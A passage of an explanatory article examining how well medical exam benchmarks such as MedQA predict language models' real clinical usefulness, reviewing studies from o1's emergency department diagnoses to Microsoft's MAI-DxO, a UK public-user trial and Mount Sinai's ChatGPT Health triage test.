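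The averages are also built from very short rankings. The studies compared about 3.6 models per task. If a task has *n* models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 Σ *d*² / ( *n* ( *n*² − 1) )

With three models and no ties, the Spearman rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two adjacent models in one of two identical rankings lowers it from 1 to 0.5. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores, because nobody had published them.

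A correlation across models of very different strength can hide a lack of any relation among the best ones. It is easy to predict that GPT-4 will beat a small model from 2023 at almost any medical task. Choosing between two models that both score 96% is another matter. If the correlation is *ρ* across a wide range of models, and the spread of benchmark scores shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was, the correlation in the narrower group is

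*u* *ρ* / √(1 − *ρ*² + *u*² *ρ*²)

Suppose that *ρ* is 0.59 across models whose MedQA scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the relation is a straight line and the scatter around it stays the same, the correlation would be about 0.14 among models with a standard deviation of 2 points. It would be about 0.01 among the top ten models on Vals AI's final leaderboard, whose scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

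A MedQA score could help reject weak models but be useless for choosing among strong ones. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that their data included no reasoning models. Their correlation comes from years when MedQA scores still differed widely.

### Practice tests and the questions clinicians ask

Later in 2025, Gong, Bang and colleagues reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of clinical practice and 3 as a mixture. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style tests of knowledge, but 45% to 69% on tests of practice. The researchers conclude that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies" for readiness to treat patients.

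Exam and practice scores can't be compared that directly. Gong and colleagues could not pool the results because the tests used different models and different ways of scoring. On HealthBench, where o3 scored 60%, a model collects points from physicians' checklists, so the score doesn't mean that 40% of its answers were wrong. The score of 46% on DiagnosisArena may be lower because the cases are harder than exam questions. Without doctors' scores on the same tests, there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from harder tasks and how much from a weakness peculiar to the models.

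Another way to judge an exam is by how closely it resembles the work. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) set up a website where clinicians enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Between March and November 2025, 357 clinicians made 1,571 choices among 12 models. About a third of their questions asked for medical knowledge or evidence, the kind of recall that the researchers associate with MedQA. Another third concerned treatment and guidelines. About a fifth were cases for diagnosis, and the rest included requests for help with documents and patient communication.

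The finding that only a third of the questions resembled MedQA probably understates the overlap, because almost all MedQA questions describe cases. One clinician on MedArena asked about the next step for a healthy 50-year-old after a first seizure. This could almost be an exam question, but it was classed as a case rather than a knowledge question. The larger difference is that clinicians wanted an explanation instead of a multiple-choice letter, and in about a fifth of conversations they sent a follow-up message before choosing the response they preferred.

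Clinicians do not always prefer the model with the higher exam score. GPT-4o ranked third on MedArena, above o1, although o1 tops Vals AI's MedQA leaderboard. This ranking does not show that GPT-4o is more accurate, because clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of their choices and mentioned depth and detail more often than accuracy.

### o1 and the emergency department

The best evidence that models improved at more than exams comes from a study of o1-preview and o1, the reasoning models that raised MedQA scores to 96%. Most of the study's six experiments asked for written answers to clinical cases, with no options to choose from. *Science* published it as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), dropping the word "superhuman" from the preprint's title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*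 (2024).

Five of them compare o1-preview with GPT-4. In one, which asked for the probability of a disease before and after a test, the two models did about equally well. These are the results of the other four:

| Experiment | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or very close diagnosis, 70 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 72.9% | 88.6% |
| Perfect score for written reasoning, 80 answers | 47 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
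| Decisions on managing a patient, five cases (median score) | 42% | 89% |
| Diagnosis in six unpublished cases (median score) | 92% | 97% |

The gain on the journal's cases was about 16 points, close to the gain on MedQA from GPT-4 with a plain prompt to o1-preview. One would expect this if the rise in exam scores reflected better medical reasoning. But the difference on the six unpublished cases could be chance, and o1-preview was not significantly better than GPT-4 or doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

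Since the journal's cases are published, o1-preview may have been trained on some of them. Its answers included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases from before its training cutoff (consistent with 87 of 109) and 73.5% of the later ones (consistent with 25 of 34). With so few later cases, the difference could easily be chance, but familiarity with the earlier cases could also have helped a little.

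For the sixth experiment, the team took 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points in each patient's care, o1 and two experienced internal medicine physicians read the record as it then stood and listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians marked the lists without being told who had written them. When asked who had written a list, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

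| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, o1's list of diagnoses included the exact or a very close diagnosis for 51 of them, compared with 42 for the better physician. By admission, the gap had narrowed to 62 against 60. The patients' records had never been public and had not been rewritten as exam questions, so neither memorised cases nor the neatness of exam questions can explain the result.

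Emergency doctors, though, spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment immediately and who can go home, which a list of diagnoses doesn't settle. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. The physicians specialised in internal medicine, not emergency care, and they worked from text alone, although in a hospital they would have seen the patient. The two markers gave the same score only 54% of the time.

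The Substack writer allenlimd adds in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the other five experiments compared o1-preview with doctors from earlier studies, and that the marking rewards long lists of possible diagnoses. A long list helps most when little is known about the patient, which is when o1 had its largest lead. The limit of five diagnoses reduced this advantage but may not have removed it, since a doctor who felt sure could list only two.

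### Microsoft's panel of AI doctors

Newer models have since taken a similar test. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (22 October 2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and argue about the diagnosis, taking the cost of each test into account. This task is closer to clinical work than answering a MedQA question.

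MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On a set of emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

Whether the doctors could look things up had a large effect on the results. In an earlier version of the comparison, described in The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, MAI-DxO scored 85%, while 21 doctors who could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues averaged 19.9%. In the published study, doctors without references scored 22%, as 박 (2026) reported in Korean in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Letting them look things up cut MAI-DxO's lead from 61 points to 47.

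The lead would probably shrink further against specialists or a team of doctors. Generalists normally refer patients like these to them, and neither took part. The journal also picks its cases because they are unusual, so 36% is a poor measure of how often generalists are right in ordinary cases.

Microsoft tried MAI-DxO with models from several companies and got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to the Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, the study's data show that much of the improvement came from stronger base models, with an additional gain from the panel. This bears on what rising exam scores mean, because general models were still getting better at hard diagnosis after MedQA scores had stopped rising.

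The simulation involved no real patients, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has begun a study with Beth Israel Deaconess to test the system in the hospital's emergency department and wards.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

A model that does well alone may not help its user much. In the study that supplied Brodeur and colleagues' six unpublished cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Doctors using GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by doctors using conventional resources.

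*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap among people without medical training. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and gave each one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches.

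| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentions one while talking to a participant | Chooses the right action when given the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and they did worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

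The three models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they saw the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants, largely because of what participants told them. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the opening message left out necessary information in 16. The participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Participants' final answers named a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 percentage points. The models had suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

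The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then tested the three models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as their scenarios. The MedQA scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the matching questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model. These simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results hardly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. That is a reason for caution about tests such as CRAFT-MD, in which a language model also plays the patient.

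The participants were acting out a scenario and had no real symptoms or fear, so people who are really ill might try harder or do worse. None of the three models was a reasoning model, and all are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether users would benefit or the gap between benchmark scores and users' results would just widen, and the trial can't show which. Nearly all the shortfall in naming conditions arose in the exchange between the person and the model, and a higher MedQA score doesn't directly improve either one's part in it.

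Professionals can also have trouble using good advice. Kucharski describes a study of an AI tool in Kenyan primary care clinics that covered nearly 1,500 real visits. The tool's recommendations agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, and it corrected potentially risky decisions in about 8% of visits. But clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggested edits to their records, and the edits they adopted were more often harmful than beneficial.

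### ChatGPT Health and the triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health. The researchers wrote 60 patient descriptions and presented each to it under 16 different conditions, which produced 960 responses. Three physicians had independently assigned each case to one of four levels of urgency.

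ChatGPT Health did well on moderately urgent cases and badly on the most and least urgent ones. It rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. It also rated 65% of the non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

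A member of OpenAI's health team, quoted by Kucharski, replied that the test itself had caused the failures. The researchers had made the model choose a single multiple-choice answer after one message, so it could not ask questions. The missed emergencies came from only two scenarios, about 85% of them from one. When OpenAI reran the test and let the model respond naturally, it asked for more information in over 80% of the worrying cases. A preprint from Macquarie University also found that the rate of missed emergencies depended heavily on the test's format.

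If OpenAI counted correctly, the point about the two scenarios is serious. Each description produced 16 responses, so two descriptions could account for at most 32 missed emergencies. If those 32 were 52% of all emergency responses, there were at most about 61 such responses, and therefore at most three emergency descriptions. If a "scenario" covers two versions of the same description, the limit is seven. Either way, the 52% would depend on a few medical situations and could change a great deal with a different selection.

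OpenAI's rerun is less convincing. Asking a follow-up question is sensible when the facts are unclear, but it doesn't send the patient to hospital, and in an emergency it delays care. The rerun would be more useful if it showed how often the model gave the right advice by the end of the conversation. OpenAI was also testing its own product. Bean and colleagues' participants often failed to supply the missing facts, so a model that depends on follow-up questions needs to be tested with real people to see whether they answer.

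A fixed list of options raises a model's score on MedQA but, according to OpenAI, lowered it in the triage test. Both can be true because an exam question is written to include everything needed to answer it, while a worried person's first message usually isn't.
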